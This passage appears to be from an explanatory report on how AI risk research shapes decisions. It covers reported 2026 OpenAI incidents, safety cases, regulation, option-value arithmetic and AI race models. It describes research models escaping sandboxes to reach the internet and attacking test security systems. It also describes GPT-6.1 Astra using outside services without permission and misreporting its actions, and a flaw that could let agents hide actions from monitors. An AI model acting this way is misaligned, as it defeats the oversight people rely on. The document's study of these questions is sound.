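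OpenAI would probably have imposed some restrictions even without the rating, because it had strengthened its hacking safeguards at every launch since February. It also had a strong commercial reason to find a version it could sell. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

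OpenAI used reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, it gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The result supported the decision to release Astra, although, as with other tests of this kind, the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The result was weak evidence about later versions, because further training can change how a model behaves.

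### The September halt

On 20 September a research model used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

The escape is a likelier cause of OpenAI's training halt than the disclosure that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI says it resumed training 11 days after the halt began, which puts the start on the day of the escape. The public heard about the halt on 25 September, hours after the disclosure, so readers of the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) could easily conclude that the disclosure caused it. However, OpenAI might have stopped only the affected run at first and widened the halt as pressure grew.

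During the training pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on escaping from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some of these let agents escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI says it then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The findings probably led to these repairs, because each one addressed a specific weakness. Publicity might have prompted the exercise, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI fixed those particular flaws.

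On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

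### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do, such as using outside services without asking, and had not always reported its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was better in other ways, such as being less lazy, but fell slightly short of the standard for release (*OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, The Business Times).

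OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. It had halted training, its chief executive had called for slower development, and Florida's attorney general wanted a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. Cancelling the release was also a smaller loss than it sounds. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions. By late 2026 Hong was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work. But OpenAI's developer conference was approaching and would have been a good occasion to show off a new model.

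OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Sol and Luna came out amid much of the same criticism, so general pressure doesn't explain why OpenAI held back Astra in particular. The test results probably do, though pressure could still have made the standard stricter. To rule that out, an outsider would need to see Astra's scores and a pass mark that OpenAI had set before the tests.

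### Rules for the next decision

Since October, OpenAI has turned some of these responses into standing procedures. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and again before public release. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These procedures could help OpenAI act on a finding faster, because staff would not have to invent the response during an emergency.

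On 30 November OpenAI proposed a new kind of if-then commitment that would cover the whole industry. Developers would agree on levels of capability and show adequate safeguards before building a model beyond the next level. At the first level, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September halt as a reason for common rules. The proposal might address the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause.

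Under such a rule, a developer would have to act even if nobody had found a specific danger. But developers would need a way to compare models. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits, so a company could still abandon them under pressure.

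### Documents that nobody understands

In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case can improve a decision only if the person who approves it understands it, and Stephen Barrett and colleagues argue that it is no longer safe to assume this. In the past, people usually had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it. Now companies work under great time pressure and can have AI write much of the document, so an executive may approve a persuasive case that nobody fully understands.

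Barrett and colleagues list four things that a decision-maker has to understand. The questions in the table apply them to the earlier example of a company whose assistant can help novices write computer worms.

| What the executive has to understand | A question she should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| The safety justification: why the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe | Why believe that only 4% of novices would persist for 18 months? |
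| The system in context: what it is and where people will use it | Could users connect it to tools that the testers never tried? |
| The decision: what it is for and what follows if it is wrong | Who would suffer if hospital networks failed? |
| The decision frame: why she is considering this choice and not another | Why release it to everyone, instead of to security teams first? |

Good answers to the first three questions are not enough if the fourth shows that she is making the wrong choice. The safety case might prove that public release is tolerable even though a limited release would provide most of the benefit at much less risk.

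To show that she understands the case, the executive would have to follow the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. For example, she might have to defend it without help from AI, or find the error in a plausible AI-written argument. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether her decision depends on it. She can leave the inner workings of the filter to her engineers if she has good reason to trust them, but she needs to understand the 4% figure herself, because at 8% the company should not release the assistant.

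The researchers tried their method on two scenarios. In the first, a fictional company called RobotCorp was deciding whether an AI agent should write software for robots that work beside people. The danger was that the agent might scheme, secretly pursuing its own aims. The researchers analysed the decision by playing the roles of the people involved. The second scenario was the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because its uncertainty and stakes are much greater. They could apply the method in both scenarios, and looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the description of the system and the safety argument.

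This is a promising result for a way of writing better safety cases, but it is not yet evidence about decision-makers. The researchers designed tests of understanding but did not give them to any decision-makers. Nobody knows whether busy executives could pass the tests or whether those who passed would make better decisions. Researchers could find out by giving executives a safety case with a serious hidden flaw, having a random half take the tests first, and comparing how many in each half approve the release.

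### Britain's testers

The UK's AI Security Institute influences developers mainly by testing their systems and telling them what it finds. It cannot prohibit a release. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by fixing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining its monitoring programs. Anthropic said the same month that a jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

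These examples are convincing evidence that research changed safeguards, because the companies acted on weaknesses that testers had described to them. But both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither describes a release that the institute prevented. If a company ignored one of the institute's reports, the institute could do little except complain.

### A Californian law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act shows how research can shape the text of a law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of researchers for advice. In their June 2025 report, they cited the history of tobacco and oil companies to argue that the public can't rely on businesses to reveal what they know about the dangers they create. They recommended more openness about safety, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting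 serious incidents. Newsom signed the act in September 2025. Its opening section names the group, and its main provisions cover all three recommendations.

The report probably influenced the law's main requirements for openness and incident reports, because the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added them after the final report appeared. It probably did not influence the protection for whistleblowers, which he had included before the researchers published a draft. Politics mattered too, because Newsom's veto had shown that a stricter bill could fail, and leading companies already published safety policies of the kind the law would require.

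The act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it lets them choose their own danger thresholds. A developer can weaken its policy as long as it publishes the change and justifies it. The research therefore changed what companies must disclose much more than what they must do when a test goes badly.

### The White House accord

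The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The administration had information about the risks. OpenAI had told it about the plan to delay Astra, and the Hugging Face break-in was widely known. Trump had also agreed with China's President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. But he considered fears about AI overblown and told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes", because its critics wanted to stop it while it was ahead of China. Given his views on the dangers and the race, he might not think even a reliable warning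 justified a binding limit. More test results could change his estimate of the danger, but they would not by themselves determine how much weight to give the race.

The accord may have had some effect. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI said this work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to admit outside evaluators, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. That was more than two weeks before the accord was signed, so the accord cannot have caused his pledge, though it may have made it harder to abandon.

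thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements are also narrower than the pledge. Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, whereas the agreements give each organisation the access its project requires. One of these organisations, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn about a bad result, though OpenAI does not have to act on it.

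State officials have reacted more forcefully, although mainly to incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Prosecutors can use an event that has already happened much more easily than a forecast or a laboratory result.

### How far causation can be shown

The evidence that findings caused decisions is strongest when the decision is narrow. The discovery of a flaw in a sandbox explains why engineers repaired it, and different test results help explain why Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections than Sonnet 4. It is much harder to show that findings made companies slow down overall. OpenAI's pauses came during a summer of real break-ins, lawsuits and public criticism, and nobody can observe what it would have done without them.

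The public record probably also makes research look more influential than it is, because companies have more reason to announce the dangers they acted on than the ones they didn't. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra despite its test results, outsiders might never have learned how close the decision was. The record can omit successes too, since a company may quietly drop a dangerous project after an early test.

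Better evidence would require companies to write down, before each major test, what they would do without the test and after each possible result. An outside evaluator could keep the record and later compare it with the decision. If a company had planned to release a model but held it back after a bad result, there would be much stronger reason to think the finding caused the change. Some doubt would remain, because an incident between the plan and the decision could also explain the change, but the records would show how often companies change their plans after a bad result.

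## When should decision-makers act instead of waiting for more evidence?

Decision-makers should act on incomplete evidence when they expect the harm from waiting to outweigh the benefit. This is hard to judge for AI because both the harm and the benefit are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits, it may be unprepared, and if AI's abilities leap forward, it may be too late to reduce the risk at all.

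In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn more strongly about the risks of acting early. They say governments could entrench measures that don't work or adopt harmful ones. Neither edition recommends particular policies.

The first edition was already out of date when it came out in January 2025. The writing had finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced that its o3 model had far surpassed earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note calling one result, on a test of abstract reasoning, a breakthrough he had until recently thought out of reach.

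### Why a high standard of evidence can miss dangers

Some people want governments to have strong evidence before they regulate AI. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The venture capitalist Martin Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood how much danger AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

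Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can prevent people from collecting it. For example, if a government refuses to make companies report accidents because nobody has shown that accidents are common, nobody may ever find out whether they are.

They also argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but may miss subtler prejudice in the words it associates with that group.

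A good record can hide a danger that has not yet caused harm. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The other biases concern the researchers. Most come from a few countries, so they may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. They also tend to benefit from new technology. One study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that their authors emphasised performance far more than ethics or users' rights. The companies that would have to obey new rules also employ or fund many AI researchers.

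These are good reasons not to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of safety. They don't show that any particular danger is real, and bias can also lead people to exaggerate danger. For instance, a research group whose donors fear a catastrophe has a reason to publicise its most alarming results.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it strengthens the case for process rules, which can produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

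They propose 15 goals for such rules. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most advanced systems. Developers would also have to document each system's purpose and basic features, assess its risks, and have an independent organisation assess them too. They would report their plans for reducing risks, what they learned from monitoring the system after release, their security measures, the computing power they used, and any procedures for shutting the system down.

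Officials would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare one company's documents with those of its rivals. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reports of serious incidents. By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals by February 2025. Britain and the United States had each met one, by creating a national institute. California has since required incident reports and protected whistleblowers.

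Companies can have a legal reason not to keep written records of dangers. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opposing lawyer win a case. If every developer had to document dangers, companies could no longer protect themselves by writing nothing down, and courts could see which ones had been careless.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that 15 requirements would be a heavy burden by saying that the largest developers have already promised to meet the most demanding ones. This is less reassuring for small companies, but most of them would be exempt if the rules applied only above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Such thresholds are crude measures of danger, but under a registration rule, a mistake would mainly lead to some unnecessary paperwork.

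Another objection is that the reports could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. This is a good answer if the reports are representative, but policymakers could get a distorted picture if companies had to report accidents and nobody measured the benefits of AI.

In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 other researchers made similar proposals. They used "evidence-based policy" to mean that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They observed that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials usually rely on trials and observational data, while economic officials also use theoretical forecasts. For AI, they wanted more evidence about marginal risk, which is the danger AI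 adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. The biology trial measured something close to this, because its comparison group could use the internet.

| Issue | Casper and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Require risk assessments by developers and independent organisations | Give developers incentives to test before release and to work with trusted outsiders |
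| Disclosure | Require detailed records, with redacted versions for the public | Require more disclosure of safety practices, especially to the public |
| Harm after release | Require monitoring and incident reports | Monitor harms and set standards for who must report what |
| Outside researchers | Make developers state whether they protect good-faith testers from penalties | Give good-faith testers legal protection |
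| Which developers to cover | Accept cost or computing power as a rough guide | Avoid relying entirely on either |

Legal protection matters because a researcher who tests a model's safeguards may have to break the company's terms of service, and could lose access or be sued. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended better defences throughout society and more work to establish where scientists agree.

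The two groups had previously disagreed more. In an earlier article, 17 of the 20 researchers had argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments made major policy commitments. Casper and colleagues objected that the article's proposals were too vague to carry out and that it did not disclose five authors' ties to industry. The 2025 proposals were more specific, and an accompanying note listed several authors' business interests.

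By then, the groups largely agreed on which evidence to collect. The idea has also spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, recommends that governments establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. But even with new reporting rules, a government must still decide whether to allow a potentially dangerous release while it waits for the reports.

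### The value of a pause

Economists began to study a similar problem in the 1970s. A government that preserves a forest can still clear it later, but one that clears it can't get the same forest back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed why this should make the government more reluctant to clear it. If planners treat the average of their estimates as certain, they ignore what they could learn by waiting and make irreversible choices too often. Henry's example was a ring road through the forests around Paris.

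OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the point with a forest that may or may not prove valuable. After a period of waiting, the government learns which is true and decides what to do. The total benefits are:

| | Forest proves valuable | Forest proves less valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve it | 320 | 60 |
| Clear it after waiting | 140 | 140 |

Suppose the two cases are equally likely. Preserving the forest forever is then worth 190 on average. If the government waits, it can preserve the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if it turns out to be less valuable, which is worth 230 on average. Clearing the forest immediately is therefore best only if clearing is worth more than 230. A planner who overlooked the option to wait would clear the forest whenever clearing was worth more than 190.

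The difference of 40 is the option value, the benefit of being able to choose after learning more:

option value = average of the best result in each case − best of the average results

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value cannot be negative. As in Good's theorem, this is because someone who learns more can still do what she would have done anyway. Fisher also points out that postponing the choice gains nothing if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime.

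The chief executive in the release example can make the same calculation. As before, she expects to lose 10 if she releases the model now and 15 if she holds it back for good. Suppose she could instead pause for one period, losing 3, and then decide.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back for good | 15 | 15 |
| Release now | 10% × 100 | 10 |
| Pause, then learn the truth | 3 + 1.5 | 4.5 |
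| Pause, then use the good but imperfect test | 3 + 4.55 | 7.55 |
| Pause and learn nothing | 3 + 10 | 13 |

If the pause would reveal the truth, it is worthwhile as long as she loses less than 8.5 by waiting. If it would only allow her to use the imperfect test, the limit is 5.45. If she would learn nothing, it isn't worthwhile, however small the loss. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the equivalent rule for a business, which should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the information is expected to be worth.

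In practice, research may not produce an answer before the pause ends. If it reveals either the truth or nothing, a pause costing 3 is worthwhile when the chance of an answer is above 35% (3 ÷ 8.5). She can apply the same test at the end of each period. If the easy experiments are finished and the next period has only a 20% chance of settling the question, she should release the model, even though she knows no more than when she began.

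A pause can also be worthwhile because it allows time to make the model safer. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives both reasons for delay: the later decision may be better informed, or the action itself may have become more beneficial. If the chief executive could use the pause to build the filter that costs 1, she would lose 4 in total, even if she never found out whether the original model was hazardous.

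### Learning by releasing

Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time, whatever the decision-maker did. That assumption is often false for AI. Researchers can test a model's knowledge of viruses before release, but they may not learn how millions of people will use it until those people have it. In such cases, a pause gives the company less information than a limited release would.

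If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model after release. Suppose a hazardous model would do only 20 of its possible 100 in damage before the company noticed and withdrew it, and the withdrawal would mean losing another 15 in revenue and benefits to users. The expected loss from releasing the model and watching it is 3.5 (10% × 35), which is less than the 4.5 from pausing to learn whether it is hazardous. Pausing would be better if a hazardous model would do more than 30 in damage before the company could withdraw it.

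The argument for waiting before release is much stronger for a downloadable model, which the company cannot recall, than for a hosted one. It is also stronger for models with abilities that could cause a disaster within hours, because even a hosted model might do most of its damage before anyone could react.

### When precaution is hard to undo

A precaution can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD notes that money spent on reducing emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs while governments wait may also be irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves in only one direction. If an AI model could speed up the development of a medicine, a company that delays the model for a year can still release it, but can't bring back patients who died during that year.

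If these lost benefits raised the loss caused by the pause itself from 3 to 12, the expected loss from pausing and learning the truth would be 13.5. The chief executive should then release the model now, because the expected loss from doing so is only 10. Decision-makers will pause too often if they count only the harm AI might do, and too rarely if they count only the benefits.

Laws can be hard to undo because companies and officials build their work around them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a new type of AI is dangerous. A permanent licensing law would cost 20 over its lifetime and prevent a loss of 100 if the AI is dangerous. The government will find out whether it is in a year, but the AI might cause a catastrophe before then. The government could also pass a temporary law that costs 4 and gives full protection for the year.

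| Choice | Expected loss if a real danger has a 10% chance of striking within the year | Expected loss if that chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never pass a law | 30 | 30 |
| Pass a permanent law now | 20 | 20 |
| Pass a temporary law, then decide | 10 | 10 |
| Wait without a law, then decide | 8.4 | 18 |

At 10%, the government's best choice is to wait without a law. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and if it is, waiting loses 28 on average (10% × 100 + 90% × 20). At 50%, the temporary law is much better than no law. The permanent law is also better than no law at 50%, but it isn't the best choice in either case. Real laws are rarely this simple, since a temporary law may become permanent through habit or expire just when people need it.

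Governments also need time to act on what they learn. Transformer warns that a law may come too late if legislators start work only after a model crosses a danger threshold and then take another 24 months to pass it. It supports laws that require companies to write and keep if-then commitments, but considers it premature for governments to set the details. Such commitments would let people who disagree about the danger agree on a response in advance. They would work only if there were some warning of the danger and testers recognised it.

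### Choosing without trusted probabilities

Informed people disagree so much about the probability of an AI catastrophe that a government may not want to base a law on any single estimate. Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision-making for such problems. Analysts list possible policies and test each one in many scenarios, usually with a computer model. They look for policies that do tolerably well in most scenarios, find where those policies fail, and try to improve them.

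Decision-makers can compare policies by regret, which is a policy's loss in a scenario minus the lowest loss that any available policy would have had there. The invented losses below illustrate this. "Resilience" means society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

| Policy | AI stays manageable | Misuse grows gradually | Control fails suddenly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
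| Reporting and resilience | 5 | 20 | 95 | 55 |
| Reporting, resilience and a halt ready for use | 10 | 22 | 50 | 10 |
| Halt development now | 40 | 45 | 40 | 40 |

A policy of reporting and resilience alone would lose 95 if control failed suddenly, compared with 40 for an immediate halt, so its regret in that scenario is 55. Adding a halt that the government could order at short notice reduces the largest regret across the scenarios to 10, although the resulting policy is not the best in any of them.

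The method doesn't require a probability for each scenario, but analysts may still judge probability when they choose which scenarios to include. If they left out sudden loss of control as absurd, reporting and resilience alone would have the lowest maximum regret, at 5. The result also depends on whether the halt would work. If the warning came too late to use, the third policy would lose 100 in the sudden scenario, and halting development now would have the lowest maximum regret.

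Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience central to their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt new methods. They recommend research on risks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Most of these measures would be useful whether AI progressed quickly or slowly, since secure software, for example, also protects a hospital from human hackers.

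"AI as Normal Technology" opposes policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, such policies would concentrate power, deprive defenders of useful tools, and make society depend on a few systems whose failure could affect everyone. This argument is strongest against restrictions that governments could not easily lift.

The case for resilience holds even if change is fast. Bengio and colleagues consider resilience important because safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. Their examples include stronger infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats.

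People who expect sudden danger object that society may have no chance to recover or learn from its mistakes. They also doubt that adoption has to be slow, since the effects of an AI system that escaped control would not depend on businesses reorganising around it. They see making powerful models widely available as a serious risk, because nobody could take back the copies if the optimistic view proved wrong.

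Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a highly capable system would not automatically gain the power to do such damage, and that people can limit what it controls. The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both sides, because the limits failed but people discovered the attack and contained the agents. A more capable system might have hidden better, so the successful response is weak evidence about what would happen next time.

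The two sides can still agree on measures that would reveal which is right. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster progress, and together they supported more transparency and auditing of AI companies. An immediate halt is much harder to agree on, because it would be a serious mistake if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, while waiting for clear evidence could be fatal if they are wrong.

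## Can research on AI risk make matters worse?

Research on AI risk can make matters worse even when its findings are true. Good's theorem leaves out how other people react to information, and London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off. For example, two farmers who don't know whose crop will fail can agree to share whatever they harvest. If, before they sign, they both learn from a forecast whose crop will fail, the other farmer has no reason to agree, and they lose the insurance they both wanted. Findings about AI reach rival companies, governments and possible attackers, any of whom may react in a way that raises the risk.

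### Learning how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down:

score = ability − care

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

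Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, their enmity is 1, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader took care of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by taking care of just under 0.2. That would give the second team almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore lowers its care to 0.3, because the second team could then overtake it only by taking no care at all, which would guarantee a disaster. In general:

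leader's care = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A close race is very dangerous when the teams know it is close. A team that knows only its own ability cuts corners on safety if that ability is low, whether or not a rival is close. Teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own, can't tell when cutting corners would help.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams. Abilities range from 0 to the maximum in the first column, and a higher maximum means ability matters more relative to cutting corners.

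| Maximum ability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but the effect of learning about rivals varies. It raises the danger in the second row, because two able teams that would otherwise have been careful may discover that they are closely matched. It lowers the danger in the third row, because enmity is weaker and a weak team may discover that it has a comfortable lead.

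In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. With exp as the exponential function, state A's chance of winning is:

exp(m × A's score) ÷ [exp(m × A's score) + exp(m × B's score)]

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 98% chance if m is 20. Knowledge of rivals' abilities made the race more dangerous only when m was high, above about 6 in the main example. When m is low, luck matters more and a state gains less by cutting corners, so even a close race is not so dangerous.

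Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that the space race was close, so the United States hurried its own satellite programme. In the nuclear missile race, the danger came from secrecy instead. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

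These histories make both effects believable, but they don't show how common either is. The researchers chose one case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private), and each case has other possible explanations. Nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Tests of models already on sale probably reveal little to rivals, who can try the models themselves, but tests of unreleased models reveal more.

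### Learning how bad a disaster would be

Information about the danger can have the opposite effect. Suppose a team values its own victory at 100 and a rival's at 0, and expects a disaster to be no worse than losing. Its enmity in the model is then 1. If the team concludes from research that a disaster would be worth −100, a rival's victory is halfway between the best and worst outcomes, so its enmity falls to 0.5. If both teams reach this conclusion, they move from the first row of the table to the third. For teams that know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster then drops from 67% to 42%.

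Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model, a higher average cost of disaster never makes the race less safe. They had in mind real differences between governments, such as a democracy's greater concern about casualties. Research that changes beliefs about the cost should have much the same effect, but only if both sides believe it. In their model, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

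Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the American government to delay. His colleagues calculated that ignition was very unlikely, though some still worried when they tested the bomb in 1945. The government had pressed ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building its own.

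An AI test often reveals both how dangerous a type of model is and which company is ahead. If a company announces that its model can break into well-defended computers, its rivals learn that such models are dangerous and that the company is ahead. An evaluator could try to reveal only the danger by describing it in detail without saying which company's model has the ability.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

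People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies it in a model of two states competing to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait or deploy one of the versions it knows how to build. Its most powerful version is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. States learn over time, and a state that fully masters the technology can use it safely.

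In one of their examples, enmity is low and one state starts ahead. A state that has learned enough to deploy a less powerful version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time it does so. The last column of this table follows from the model's rules, assuming the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon.

| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
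|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait while one is ahead, then use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits, but both use their most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use their most powerful version | 17% |
| 6% | Both always use their most powerful version | 6% |

A small advance in safety can be worse than none. Research that reduced the danger of the powerful version from 18% to 16% would almost double the risk of the whole race, because both states would start using that version immediately. A larger reduction, to 6%, would make the race safer.

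Safeguards also help when they don't change what people do. If two bitter enemies would deploy their most powerful technology anyway, making it safer reduces the number of disasters. The same is true once a technology is safe enough that both sides already use it at full power. In this example, every further improvement below about 17% lowers the risk. In the model, reducing enmity never raises the risk, so it is a safer aim than a modest technical improvement.

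Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes keep small safety advances to themselves until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have avoided partly because a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. A partial improvement might persuade governments to deploy such weapons while serious risks remained. But they do not think safety research is generally harmful. Their paper is a preliminary study of a model and does not measure how governments or companies behave.

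AI companies do sometimes release a model because they have a safeguard for it. Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4 on time because it had already built the stronger protections that its policy required. Whether those protections reduced the total risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. They helped if it would have found a reason to release the model anyway, but if it would have held the model back, they made the release possible, along with whatever danger remained. Competition between AI companies is intense enough that release without the safeguards is often a realistic possibility, which favours building them.

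### What publication gives away

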